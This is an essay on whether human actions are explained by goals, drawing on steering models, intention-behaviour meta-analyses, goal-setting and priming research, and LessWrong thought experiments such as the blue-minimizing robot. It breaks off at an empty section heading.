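The model also suggests another possible explanation for the driver's wrong turn. Years of weekday mornings have given the left turn a lasting advantage, and her intention to go to the shop fades while she thinks about something else. She might then turn left even though the junction neither triggers the turn by itself nor revives her goal of getting to work. Nobody has shown that adult drivers work like babies reaching for lids, but if they do, she should be more likely to go wrong the longer it is since she last thought about the shop.

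### A route nobody planned

Engineers have often built robots that map their surroundings, plan a path and then follow it. In *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003) argue that in simple scenes neither people nor robots need the map or the plan.

They based their model on people walking around a large room in headsets that showed a virtual scene. In the first experiment, a target appeared 5° to 25° to one side and 2 to 8 metres away, and people turned towards it more quickly if it was further to the side or closer. In the second, an obstacle appeared close to the straight line between the walker and a target. People turned away more quickly if the obstacle was near them and almost straight ahead.

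In the model, three things determine how a walker's turning changes from moment to moment. They are a resistance to turning, a pull towards the target and a push away from each obstacle. With the numbers that best fitted the walks, the pull is

7.5 × angle to target × (e^(−0.4 × distance) + 0.4).

For a target 20° to the side, the pull is about 90 degrees per second per second at 4 metres and about 66 at 8 metres. It never disappears, so a walker can steer towards something far away. Obstacles have a noticeable effect only if they are less than about 4 metres ahead and within 30° of the direction of travel.

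Fajen and colleagues then simulated a walker with an obstacle between her heading and the direction of the target. If the obstacle and the target were more than about 10° apart, she passed the obstacle on the target's side. If they were less than about 7° apart, she went round the other way. At angles in between, the side depended on how far away the target was. This result is more interesting than the model's close match with the original walks, because Fajen and colleagues had fitted the model's parameters to those walks but had not given it a rule for choosing a side. The simulated walker never compares two routes. Her route results from many small turns, each of which depends on where she is at the time.

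This does not make the walker passive, either. Warren (2013) reports that people who bounce a ball rhythmically use information to adjust what they are doing, rather than relying only on a rhythm that would stay stable without correction. Fajen and colleagues limit their claim to simple scenes in which the walker can see the target and the obstacles. In a maze, she would probably need to know more about the layout.

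The equation, however, includes the target from the start. Participants "were simply asked to walk to the goal", and without the pull towards it, the simulated walker avoids obstacles but otherwise goes straight on for ever. The modeller also has to decide which objects are targets. A chair is a target for someone who wants to sit down, but an obstacle for someone crossing the room to open a window. Its position and appearance are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which it is.

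It is less clear whether the walker needs a goal in the strict sense, because she could steer by the present direction of a visible target, as a torpedo does. *A Neural Model of Visually Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection* explains the same kind of behaviour with a network that does represent the goal, so the path alone cannot show whether the walker represents one. A better test is to make the target invisible. People can walk fairly accurately with their eyes shut to a spot they have just seen several metres away, which shows that they can represent where they are going, though they may not need to when they can see it.

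### Taking a canoe through rapids

People do make plans for longer or more dangerous undertakings. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that even these plans are resources for action and do not determine it. In one of her examples, a canoeist about to go down a series of rapids may decide from the bank to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then work her way across to the right. Once in the current, she responds to the water and relies on her skill in handling the canoe. Suchman thinks the plan is useful because it puts the canoeist in the best position to use that skill.

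In her main study, Suchman observed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it chose its instructions by matching what users did to steps in the plan. But it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button or opening the cover. It could not tell what users were saying to each other or how they had understood the last instruction, so it could go on displaying steps for a job they were not doing. The study shows that people's actions often did not fit the designers' plan, but it is weaker evidence that they were not following plans of their own.

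Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that people cope with changing circumstances by forming and updating symbols that represent the situation, and that programs which do the same can also respond flexibly. In their view, a plan can be a strategy that makes each action depend on what the person encounters, rather than a fixed list of movements, so the canoeist can still be following a plan when she swerves to avoid a rock. Simon had made a similar point about the ant, which also has a destination and adapts to obstacles.

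Much of this disagreement is about the word "plan". If a plan is a fixed sequence of movements, Suchman is right, but few of her opponents thought people acted from plans of that kind. Even Miller, Galanter and Pribram's letter-writer worked out the details as they came up. The word could instead cover any strategy for responding to circumstances, which would make Vera and Simon right, but then the ant's rule of going round what it can't climb may also be a plan.

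If Suchman's canoeist had decided to keep to the right instead, and so had entered the rapids on that side, her plan would have determined her course but not her individual paddle strokes. Suchman's argument gives no reason to doubt that she wanted to reach the bottom without capsizing, whichever plan she made.

### Habits that keep themselves going

On the usual view of habits, each link between a cue and a response can exist by itself. An older tradition, which included the philosopher John Dewey, treats habits as more like parts of a living thing. Exercising a habit keeps it alive, and habits depend on one another. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) takes up this idea and describes people as webs of habits.

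A woman runs before breakfast. Running makes her tired by ten in the evening, so she goes to bed early and wakes in time to run again. A friend in the park also expects to see her. No single habit sustains this pattern, and it can continue without her aiming at it. It is also fragile. After two weeks of flu, she may stop running, stay up late and lose touch with the friend.

Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran showed in a 2014 simulation that a habit can maintain itself in this way. Their robot had no goals or rewards. Whenever it passed through a combination of sensing and moving, it became more likely to behave the same way there again, and patterns faded if it did not repeat them. It could settle into regular behaviour that lasted only because the robot kept producing it. Such behaviour resembles the value-free habits that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig describe.

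The organic view also holds that habits support or undermine one another, which provides a way to judge when a habit is bad for someone. González de la Torre and colleagues apply this view to digital platforms, whose designers try to keep users coming back. To a behaviourist, a user who checks her phone every few minutes has simply learned a response that the platform rewards. González de la Torre and colleagues think such a habit can harm her even though it holds her attention. They argue that platforms separate habits from the rest of a person's life and manage them as a collection of behavioural patterns.

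A self-maintaining habit could produce order without a goal, because it can persist without anyone representing an outcome. But there is little evidence that human habits work this way. A simulation shows that such habits are possible, and the runner's routine has a more ordinary explanation: she likes running and goes to bed early so that she can do it. The organic view would gain support if disrupting one habit weakened others that had different cues, while the person still wanted what those habits brought her. If the habits shared a cue, the usual theory would predict the same result.

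### Why were the fingers moving at all?

In the experiments on fingers and walking, the researchers supplied the goal by telling people to move their fingers or walk to a target. When everyone in an experiment has the same goal, differences in behaviour have to come from something else, such as speed or the position of an obstacle. Such an experiment cannot show that goals are unimportant, just as giving every plant the same amount of water cannot show that plants don't need water.

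The finger experiment does show that a goal can explain an action without explaining its form. The participant moved her fingers because she wanted to follow the instructions, but that does not explain why they fell into step, since she had set out to do the opposite. Even if she switched because she wanted an easier movement, we would still have to explain why her fingers became unsteady before the switch and why slowing down did not reverse it. According to Fuchs and Kelso, the same model applies to two people who move while watching each other. Two friends out walking can fall into step without either of them trying to.

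None of these models explains the intention itself. Kelso and colleagues put in the intended phase by hand, and Fajen and colleagues put in the target. Wanting something may itself be a pattern that emerges in the brain and body, in which case a better model would explain the intention as well.

Even if such a model succeeded, explanations by goals could still be true. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, follows the philosopher Elliott Sober in arguing that an explanation at one level does not rule out an explanation at another. A well-known example is the square peg that fits a square hole but not a round one. Its shape explains this, and so would a complete description of its particles. The argument shows only that both kinds of explanation can be true, not that a particular person had a particular goal.

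Suppose the driver parks near the shop and crosses the square with a friend. A steering model might predict which side of a bench she will pass, and a coordination model might predict that the two will fall into step. But neither model could predict that she will walk to the baker's rather than the bank next door unless the modeller already knew that she wants bread.

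## How well do goals predict what people do?

Someone who knows that the driver wants bread can guess which shop she will enter. To test how well goals predict behaviour in general, psychologists ask people what they intend to do and later check whether they did it. They also run experiments that give people new goals or strengthen existing ones. Both kinds of research show that goals matter, but about half of the people who intend to be physically active don't manage it.

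### From intention to action

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) distinguishes the intention to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from the intention to do something specific, such as exercising five times a week. Most studies measure the second kind. The paper combines six meta-analyses, which together pool the results of 465 studies, and finds an average correlation of 0.42 between what people intended and what they later did. Differences in intention therefore account for about 18% (0.42²) of the differences in behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found almost the same correlation, 0.41, in 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants.

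These figures may exaggerate the influence of intentions. A woman who ran all last month will probably say she intends to keep running, but she may then run out of habit. When researchers allow for past behaviour, the correlation falls to 0.22. This correction could go too far, though, since she may have run last month because she intended to. The results also depend on how researchers measure behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions and people's sense of control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% in objectively measured behaviour.

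A correlation does not reveal how many people do what they intended. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, describe a more direct measure, the intention-behaviour gap:

gap = people who intended to act but did not ÷ all people who intended to act.

Rhodes and de Bruijn found that 46% of people who intended to be physically active were not, and a 2023 update covering about 29,600 people put this gap at 47.6%. The update's pooled figures also imply that only about one in seven people who did not intend to be active were active anyway. People who intended to be active were nearly four times as likely to be active as those who did not.

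People who don't carry out an intention may still be acting on a goal, so a gap of nearly half does not mean that half of what people do has no goal. Some people forget. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intention after five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others change their minds or put a different goal first. A woman who meant to go running but stays in to finish a report is still acting on a goal.

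The figure also comes from a behaviour that researchers study partly because so many people fail at it. They rarely measure how often people fail to carry out everyday intentions, such as buying bread. Rebar and colleagues started from what people were doing, asked whether they had intended it, and found that 76% of actions matched an intention.

Intentions predict behaviour best when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people whose intentions changed more. Jekauc and colleagues report that, in another study, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active came from changes within the same person over time. They warn that a correlation across people therefore reveals little about whether a particular woman will run on the days when she most intends to.

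Habit also affects how well intentions predict behaviour. According to Sheeran and Webb, some experience with a behaviour makes intentions better predictors because it makes them more stable, but a lot of experience makes them worse because the behaviour becomes automatic. Habit may also help people do what they intend. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), a study of 1,670 students, those who both intended to be physically active and were active reported more planning and stronger exercise habits than the other groups. However, the students reported their current activity, so their habits could be a result of being active as well as a cause.

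### Experiments that change intentions

Intention and behaviour could be correlated because something else, such as having a friend who runs, affects both. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. They measured the effects by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. An effect of 0.36 means that the average person in the treatment group does more of the behaviour than about 64% of the comparison group.

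Prestwich and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, take this as a sign that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested. In their 2022 review, Conner and Norman similarly point out that the experimental effects, expressed as correlations, are only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 in correlational research.

This comparison is misleading. The experimental figures describe how behaviour relates to being in the treatment group, and the treatments changed intentions by only about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.42 came entirely from the effect of intentions on behaviour, a change of 0.66 in intentions should change behaviour by about

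0.42 × 0.66 ≈ 0.28.

The table shows the same calculation for two later meta-analyses, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) on physical activity and McDermott and colleagues (2016) on physical activity and healthy eating.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intentions | Change in behaviour | Change the correlation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
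| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

In two of the three, behaviour changed more than the correlation predicts. But the treatments could also have worked in other ways, for example by making people more confident. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Comparing the two sets of experiments gives a rough estimate of what the intentions themselves contributed:

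(0.36 − 0.20) ÷ (0.66 − 0.07) ≈ 0.27.

Strengthening someone's intention by one standard deviation would then change their behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sets of experiments probably differed in other respects too, so this estimate could easily be wrong. Still, it is close to 0.22, the correlation that remains after researchers allow for past behaviour. Intentions seem to cause a modest share of behaviour.

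### Specific and difficult goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham studied how specific goals affect performance. In a typical experiment, some participants try to reach a specific, difficult number of correct answers, while others are told only to do their best. Those with specific goals usually perform better. Locke and Latham reported in 2002 that average effect sizes in different meta-analyses ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) found a smaller average of 0.34 when they tried to separate the effect of setting a goal from the rest of the treatment.

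Locke and Latham think that a goal directs attention to what matters for reaching it, and that people work harder and longer for a difficult goal than for an easy one. A goal can also prompt them to look for better methods. Someone with a target of twenty correct answers knows that fifteen is not enough, whereas someone only trying to do her best could decide that fifteen was her best. The effect depends on whether people accept the goal, are able to reach it and find out how they are doing. On a complicated task that they have not yet learned, a difficult target can make their performance worse, because they focus on the result instead of working out how to do the task.

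Ambitious goals can improve performance while widening the intention-behaviour gap. Sheeran and Webb cite research by Zhang and Fishbach in which people with optimistic goals worked harder and did better than people with realistic ones. A student who aims to write ten pages and writes seven has fallen short of her intention, but she has written more than a student who aims for five and writes five. The share of intentions that people carry out is therefore a poor measure of how much their goals affect them.

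Goal-setting experiments provide better evidence than surveys do that people act on goals in the strict sense, because the experimenter changes the outcome that people represent and their behaviour changes with it. But as in the experiments on walking and finger movements, the experimenter supplies the goal, and participants have already agreed to cooperate. The results therefore show that people can use a goal to guide what they do, but not how often they do so when nobody has given them one.

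### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed helping people carry out their intentions by having them decide in advance when, where and how they will act, in the form "If situation Y arises, then I will do X." Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention. On her way to the shop, the driver might tell herself, "If I reach the junction, then I will drive straight on." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links a cue to a response, so that the situation triggers the action. She no longer has to remember the shop all the way to the junction, because seeing the junction should remind her or even prompt the response directly.

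Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that planning had an average effect of 0.65 on goal achievement across 94 tests, which would put the average planner ahead of about 74% of people without a plan. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, covered 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better if they had the if-then form, if people rehearsed them and if people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

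Such averages will be too high if researchers publish successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones, so large individual trials are a useful check. In a trial with 877 participants at a private gym, Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked some to choose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and the others to record when they had exercised over the previous two. Planning made no difference to how often people came, although most participants thought it was helpful. Carrera and colleagues contrast this with trials in which similar prompts increased one-off actions such as voting and getting vaccinated. A reminder helps someone who might forget a vaccination, but a gym member may remember to exercise and still not feel like it. However, the participants only chose times and did not link a cue to a response in the if-then form.

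Both sides of the debate can cite if-then plans as evidence. Habit theorists can point out that these plans work like habits, since a cue prompts a response that the person might otherwise fail to make. Defenders of goals can reply that the person created the link deliberately, to get something she wanted, and without the months of repetition that a habit often takes. Both descriptions can be true, because the person chooses the plan to serve a goal and a cue may then start the action.

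The evidence is less clear about whether the goal still matters when the cue appears. Plans have larger effects in people who are strongly motivated, which suggests that the goal might still matter, but those people may also have planned more carefully. A better test would be to remove the goal after the person has made the plan. If the driver hears on the radio that the shop has burned down and turns round at once, her action still depends on her goal, but if she still drives straight on when she sees the junction, the link between cue and action no longer depends on what she wants.

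### Staying with a chosen goal

People often stick to a goal when something better comes along. Psychologists tend to treat this as a mistake, and many explain it by sunk costs, meaning that people carry on with a project because of what they have already put into it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that persistence can be sensible.

People can become attached to a goal before they start working towards it. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals and learned how much effort each would take either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice once they knew the effort involved, though they had not yet made any.

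In another experiment, by Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a goal in small steps while the values of that goal and the alternatives kept changing. As they made progress, they paid less and less attention to the alternatives, even though they should sometimes have switched, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. The people most committed to their goals were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

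Participants were readier to switch goals when their current goal lost value than when an alternative gained the same amount. Someone who compared the two goals would be equally ready to switch in both cases. In a hypothetical case where both goals start at 10 points, the alternative ends up 4 points ahead whether the current goal falls to 6 or the alternative rises to 14. Holton and colleagues suggest that people check the current goal against a stored standard, such as the usual rate of progress, instead of repeatedly comparing it with every alternative. Animals seem to decide in a similar way when to leave a patch of food.

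This could help people in several ways. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe while she shops, and a housemate can buy the pasta without worrying that she will change her mind. Commitment may also protect her from temptation. In the morning she would rather cook than buy an expensive takeaway, but she might prefer the takeaway when she is hungry and walking past the shop. A definite goal can also motivate people when their reasons for having it are too remote to do so. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but want to win once the game has started.

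Persistence of this kind is different from habit. If the shop has no lasagne sheets, the cook may drive to another shop even though making something else would be easier. She sticks to her goal but changes how she pursues it, whereas someone acting on habit repeats the same actions and may ignore the outcome. Habit and goal pursuit can also work together. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to choose goals by how well similar choices had turned out before, without planning ahead, but then planned how to reach them.

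The experiments are good evidence that choosing a goal changes what people notice and do, but weaker evidence that people persist because it benefits them. In the laboratory, people usually lose money or points by staying committed, and the case that commitment helps them rests on arguments about life outside the laboratory. If persistence is an adaptation to temptation and limited attention, people should commit more firmly when temptation is likely or options are hard to compare. Holton and colleagues list whether people do this as an open question. To support the claim that goals suppress temptations, they cite a study in which reminding people of a personal goal, such as studying, slowed their recognition of a tempting word, such as "basketball". That study used priming, a method whose findings have often failed to replicate.

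### Can a word give someone a goal?

In priming experiments, people see words or pictures that are supposed to influence them without their realising it. The psychologist John Bargh used this method to argue that people can pursue goals unconsciously. In a 2001 paper with Gollwitzer and others, some participants began with a word-search puzzle containing words such as "win" and "achieve", while others began with one containing neutral words. The first group then found more words in further puzzles. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well.

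The words might instead have brought the idea of success to mind, and an idea can briefly influence behaviour without being a goal. To separate these possibilities, Bargh and colleagues looked for several signs of a goal. An idea's influence should fade within minutes, but a goal's should last or even grow until the person reaches it. A person with a goal should also keep trying when something gets in the way and return to the task after an interruption. They reported all of these effects. Other researchers added that a primed goal should have more influence on people who value the outcome, and less once they have achieved it. These signs are reasonable and resemble Wiegman's conditions for explaining an action by a goal, but they are only useful if the original effects are real.

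Weingarten, Albarracín and colleagues (2016) combined 352 results from 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or a goal. They included only effects on what people did, not on attitudes or on how easily an idea came to mind. The average effect was about 0.35. It was larger when people valued the behaviour the words suggested, and there was some evidence that it lasted, as the goal theory predicts.

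Weingarten and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers had left unsuccessful studies unpublished. One method, trim-and-fill, checks whether small studies have unusually large effects, estimates how many results are missing, and adds imaginary results to restore the balance. One version added only nine, which suggests little bias. But trim-and-fill often corrects too little when researchers publish mainly statistically significant results.

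Lodder and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 in 246 experiments that reminded people of money, about the same as in the research on words, but they also found clear evidence of publication bias. A large multi-laboratory project had already failed to reproduce the money effect it tested. Another failed to reproduce a well-known finding that words connected with hostility make people judge a stranger as more hostile.

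Neither failure is direct evidence against primed goals, since thinking about money or hostility need not involve wanting anything. Harris, Coburn, Rohrer and Pashler (2013) ran a more relevant test. They repeated two of Bargh and colleagues' experiments with achievement words and did not find the effect in either. These two results do not outweigh the average effect across 133 studies, but they concern the experiments that had provided the strongest evidence for primed goals.

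Even a reliable effect would not show that the goal was unconscious or acted by itself. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, points out that participants in these experiments already have the conscious goal of doing the task. A word such as "win" might affect how they pursue that goal without giving them a new one. Srinivasan also questions how researchers establish that people were unaware of the words. Many researchers test separately whether participants can classify the hidden words and report that they could not do so reliably, but failing to detect awareness does not prove that there was none.

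Words can plausibly have a small influence on people who already value what the words suggest, but the experiments do not show that a hidden word can give someone a goal that she then pursues without knowing it. This lack of evidence is a problem for Bargh's theory, but not for the ordinary idea that people can act on goals they are not thinking about, as the tennis player may do when he returns a serve.

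## Are people agents who pursue their goals badly, or not agents at all?

Psychologists who speak of an intention-behaviour gap assume that people who fail to act as they intended had a goal and fell short of it. Contributors to LessWrong, a website about reasoning and decision-making, have debated the more radical idea that people have no goals in any sense that would explain most of what they do. They offer essays and thought experiments with very little data, but they are often clearer than the psychologists about what pursuing a goal would involve.

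### Watching cartoons to become a comedian

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon (2010) discusses another contributor's example of a man who wants only one thing in life, to be a great comedian, and prepares by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. She asks why so many people act this way. She accepts that people have goals in three limited senses: they tell themselves and others that they are aiming at something, they look for activities that suit the role they see themselves in, and they sometimes feel glad or disappointed about the result. The man in the example could have goals in all three senses.

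Salamon then lists what people do not do automatically. They don't ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they could tell if they had achieved it. They are not especially curious about information that would help, and they don't collect it. They seldom test unfamiliar methods, track which ones work and put most of their effort into those. They also don't check that they really want the goal, or arrange their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated. Many people train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries.

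Her explanation starts from a child of eight who fails a calculus test. He fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so we need not suppose that he is afraid of success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are similarly ineffective, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work. She adds that abstract reasoning has little influence on what motivates people. People may know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe, but they may have to walk across it many times before they stop feeling that they will fall.

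The list describes how to pursue a goal well, but having a goal requires less. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food can meet Dickinson's criteria without working out how to measure its progress. Similarly, the London commuters who found a better route only because of a strike could have wanted a quicker journey even though they had not tested the alternatives.

Another reply is that thinking strategically takes time, and a quick guess is often good enough. This works better for some of her examples than for others. Suppose a typing course takes 20 hours and saves a two-finger typist 15 minutes every working day. She would recover those hours in 80 working days, so the time needed to learn hardly explains why someone who types for a living never takes a course. However, she may never have done the sum, and a person with a goal can easily make that mistake.

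### Urges and stated goals

Joe studies long hours and is proud of how driven he is. While studying, he often looks out of the window or doodles. A friend sent him a list of the university subjects that lead to the highest earnings, but he has not read it. A cynic would say that Joe doesn't care about success and only wants to look ambitious.

Some of the rationality writers prefer an explanation that requires no hidden motive, which they summarise as "humans are not agents". They distinguish urges, which are immediate pulls such as wanting the cup of hot cocoa on the table, from the goals people tell themselves they have. A person's urges can differ from her goals just as her expectations can differ from her stated beliefs. For example, someone who denies that ghosts exist may still be frightened in a haunted house. Joe sincerely has the goal, but it does not give him an urge to read the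 list. On this view, the brain is bad at connecting goals with effective actions, and it sometimes rewards people for doing something merely associated with the goal, such as sitting at a desk.

In the philosophical article *Urges*, Shaw (2024) distinguishes more finely between an urge, the conscious experience of it and the person's exercise of control over it. Joe could therefore drift towards the window because of an urge he has not noticed, and his account of why he stopped reading would then be no better than the tennis player's account of his backhand.

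The main argument against hidden motives is that people also plan badly for goals they clearly care about. A cynic may say that someone who doesn't research hospitals for her mother doesn't much care about her. But people are supposedly just as bad at comparing hospitals for themselves, and nobody thinks they are indifferent to their own survival. Lonely people also seldom practise their social skills systematically, so even popularity, the cynic's favourite hidden goal, gets little planning. This comparison between goals is a good test for hidden motives, but nobody in the debate provides figures on hospitals, and people may not compare hospitals in either case because they trust their doctor.

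The slogan claims more than the argument supports. The argument makes it plausible that people often fail to act on their goals when the next step is dull. But the same writers point out that nobody has an urge to take a car for an oil change. The owner goes because she wants the car to keep running and believes the oil change will help, so on that occasion, at least, she meets the ordinary description of an agent.

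### Sugar and contraception

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) brought the idea to the rationality writers. The usual example is the taste for sugar. When sweet food was scarce, this taste led people to eat ripe fruit, which helped them survive and have children. Shops are now full of biscuits, and people still have the same taste, though following it can make them ill. Someone whose goal was to spread her genes would hardly ever eat a biscuit unless she were starving.

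A woman who takes a biscuit is not trying to maximise her reproductive fitness. A biologist who attributed that goal to her would be confusing the function of her taste for sugar with something she wants. This rules out only that one goal. She may still want the biscuit, and if the tin is empty, she can look in the cupboard and then, if necessary, go to the shop.

Contraception is a stronger example of the same point. People who use it clearly fail to maximise their fitness, since they reduce the number of their descendants. But they are also planning ahead to have sex without having children, often with a technology that did not exist while their desires were evolving. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence that they pursue personal goals, even though it counts against the evolutionary one. People can execute adaptations and pursue goals at the same time if one of those adaptations is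 the ability to imagine outcomes and choose between ways of reaching them.

Defenders of the urge view reply by asking whether a desire stays the same when circumstances change. Imagine a dieter tempted by a biscuit in front of her. She would not bother to press a red button that sent a biscuit from the shop directly into her stomach, but she would gladly press a green button that removed the temptation, even though she would then eat fewer biscuits. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse to press one that removed his ambition. The defenders conclude that the boy has a preference and the dieter has only an urge.

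The red button is a poor test because the dieter may refuse it simply because she wants to taste a biscuit and doesn't care whether one is in her stomach. The green button shows that she would rather not have the desire, as many smokers would rather not want cigarettes. But a smoker who wishes he could stop may still drive to a petrol station at midnight when the nearest shop is shut. Because of his craving, he chooses a route that leads to cigarettes, even if he would rather not have the craving.

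### A robot that shoots at blue things

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and measures how blue the image is. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at that part of the scene and moves on. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

Then someone puts a grey projector in the room, which produces a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots at the hologram, with no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot does nothing to stop them and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander also supposes that the robot has a separate module with human intelligence that understands holograms and lenses perfectly. The robot still shoots at the same things, because nothing connects what the module knows with the laser.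 The module might be horrified at the robot's behaviour and wonder why it lacks the will to pursue its goal.

Alexander answers that the robot never had a goal. Perhaps the US Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. The department's purpose explains why the program contains a threshold for blue, and why the robot usually did something useful in the conditions its designers expected. But an engineer needs the program to predict what the robot will do after someone fits the lens. Evolution explains the taste for sugar in roughly the same way as the department's purpose explains the program, except that evolution had no purpose.

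The robot has no goal, even if having one requires only feedback, which is a low standard. After it fires, it does not check whether the blue has gone, so it lacks the second test in Miller, Galanter and Pribram's loop. As one comment on Alexander's post points out, the more important omission is that the robot's choice of action does not depend on how each action would affect the future.

Another comment makes the example less decisive. A second robot could represent the world as a grid of coloured cells, predict that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and choose the action it expects to leave the least blue. This robot has a goal, but it would also shoot at the hologram, because its model of the world doesn't include projectors. The two robots therefore behave alike in Alexander's tests. To tell them apart, an experimenter could add to the second robot's model a switch that turns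 all the blue cells grey at once. The second robot would then use the switch, while the first would keep shooting, whatever information its clever module received.

Failing in odd circumstances is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal. One machine plays Connect 4 by searching for moves that lead to a win. If someone briefly blocks the top of the board, the machine drops its piece, does not detect that it never landed, and plays on. Some people wrongly conclude from this that the machine was not trying to win. A human player might also play on if her opponent secretly removed one of her pieces, and she would still be trying to win, with a false belief about the board.

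People sometimes resemble Alexander's robot. The regular popcorn eaters disliked the stale popcorn and ate it anyway, and knowing that a glass floor is safe does little to calm the person standing on it. But someone who wants to get rid of a hologram and learns how it works will usually unplug the projector.

### Are tendencies better predictors?

One contributor to the debate drew the strongest conclusion, that anyone who wants to predict people should talk about their tendencies and forget their goals. He argued that most people repeat the same activities day after day, so any goal they have must be a strange one. But ordinary goals can also require repetition, since a person who eats lunch will be hungry again by evening, and rent is due every month.

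Alexander makes a more careful argument in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*. In his example, Bob says that a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten this answer, he says that a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five. He gives the same answers if asked again. A modeller could fit a formula to them based on the thief's wealth, the amount stolen, and perhaps how hungry Bob is. But the formula would horrify Bob, and if he sees his two answers together he will probably change one. Alexander therefore hesitates to call the formula Bob's preference. He would say that Bob has a tendency to give each answer, along with other tendencies towards fairness and consistency. A tendency that Bob still endorses after comparing it with the others is about the closest thing he has to a preference.

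Bob's correction is hard to explain without goals. He changes his answer because it does not match what he is trying to achieve, a fair sentence, and goals are supposed to guide behaviour in this way. His first answers may not even have been inconsistent, because he may have been judging an armed robbery and a fraud. A comment on the post suggests that people picture the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet.

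Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". In decision theory an agent has consistent preferences and probabilities, and one reason for the requirement is that inconsistency can be expensive. Alexander uses the example of someone who thinks a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and also a two-thirds chance of landing tails. She should accept a bet that pays her $1 on heads and costs her $2 on tails, since she expects to break even:

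⅔ × $1 − ⅓ × $2 = 0.

For the same reason, she should accept a bet that pays $1 on tails and costs $2 on heads. Together, the bets lose her $1 whichever way the coin lands. Real people often avoid such losses by refusing to bet, even when the odds are attractive given their stated beliefs. They are not agents in the decision theorist's sense, but someone with muddled beliefs about a coin can still drive to a shop because she wants bread.

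One can always make the stricter sense fit people by attributing complicated enough preferences to them. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* accepts that an "insanely complex" function could in principle describe a person's preferences, but asks whether it would be the most useful model or the one least likely to mislead. A function that needs a new term whenever someone does something unexpected doesn't predict what they will do.

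There is some evidence that the standard theories of rational choice leave a lot out. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected over 90,000 decisions from people playing more than 2,400 simple two-player games for the first time. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. This does not show that the players had no goals. The games differ in their payoffs, so a model that predicts choices from payoffs may well be capturing how people pursue their goals.

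The rationality writers themselves describe a case where goals predict behaviour better than past actions do. Someone playing *Civilization IV* against the computer cannot work through its program, but she knows it will probably attack an undefended city, because taking cities helps it win. With only a record of its past moves, she could not predict what it would do in a position she had not seen before.

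### Planning as something people copy

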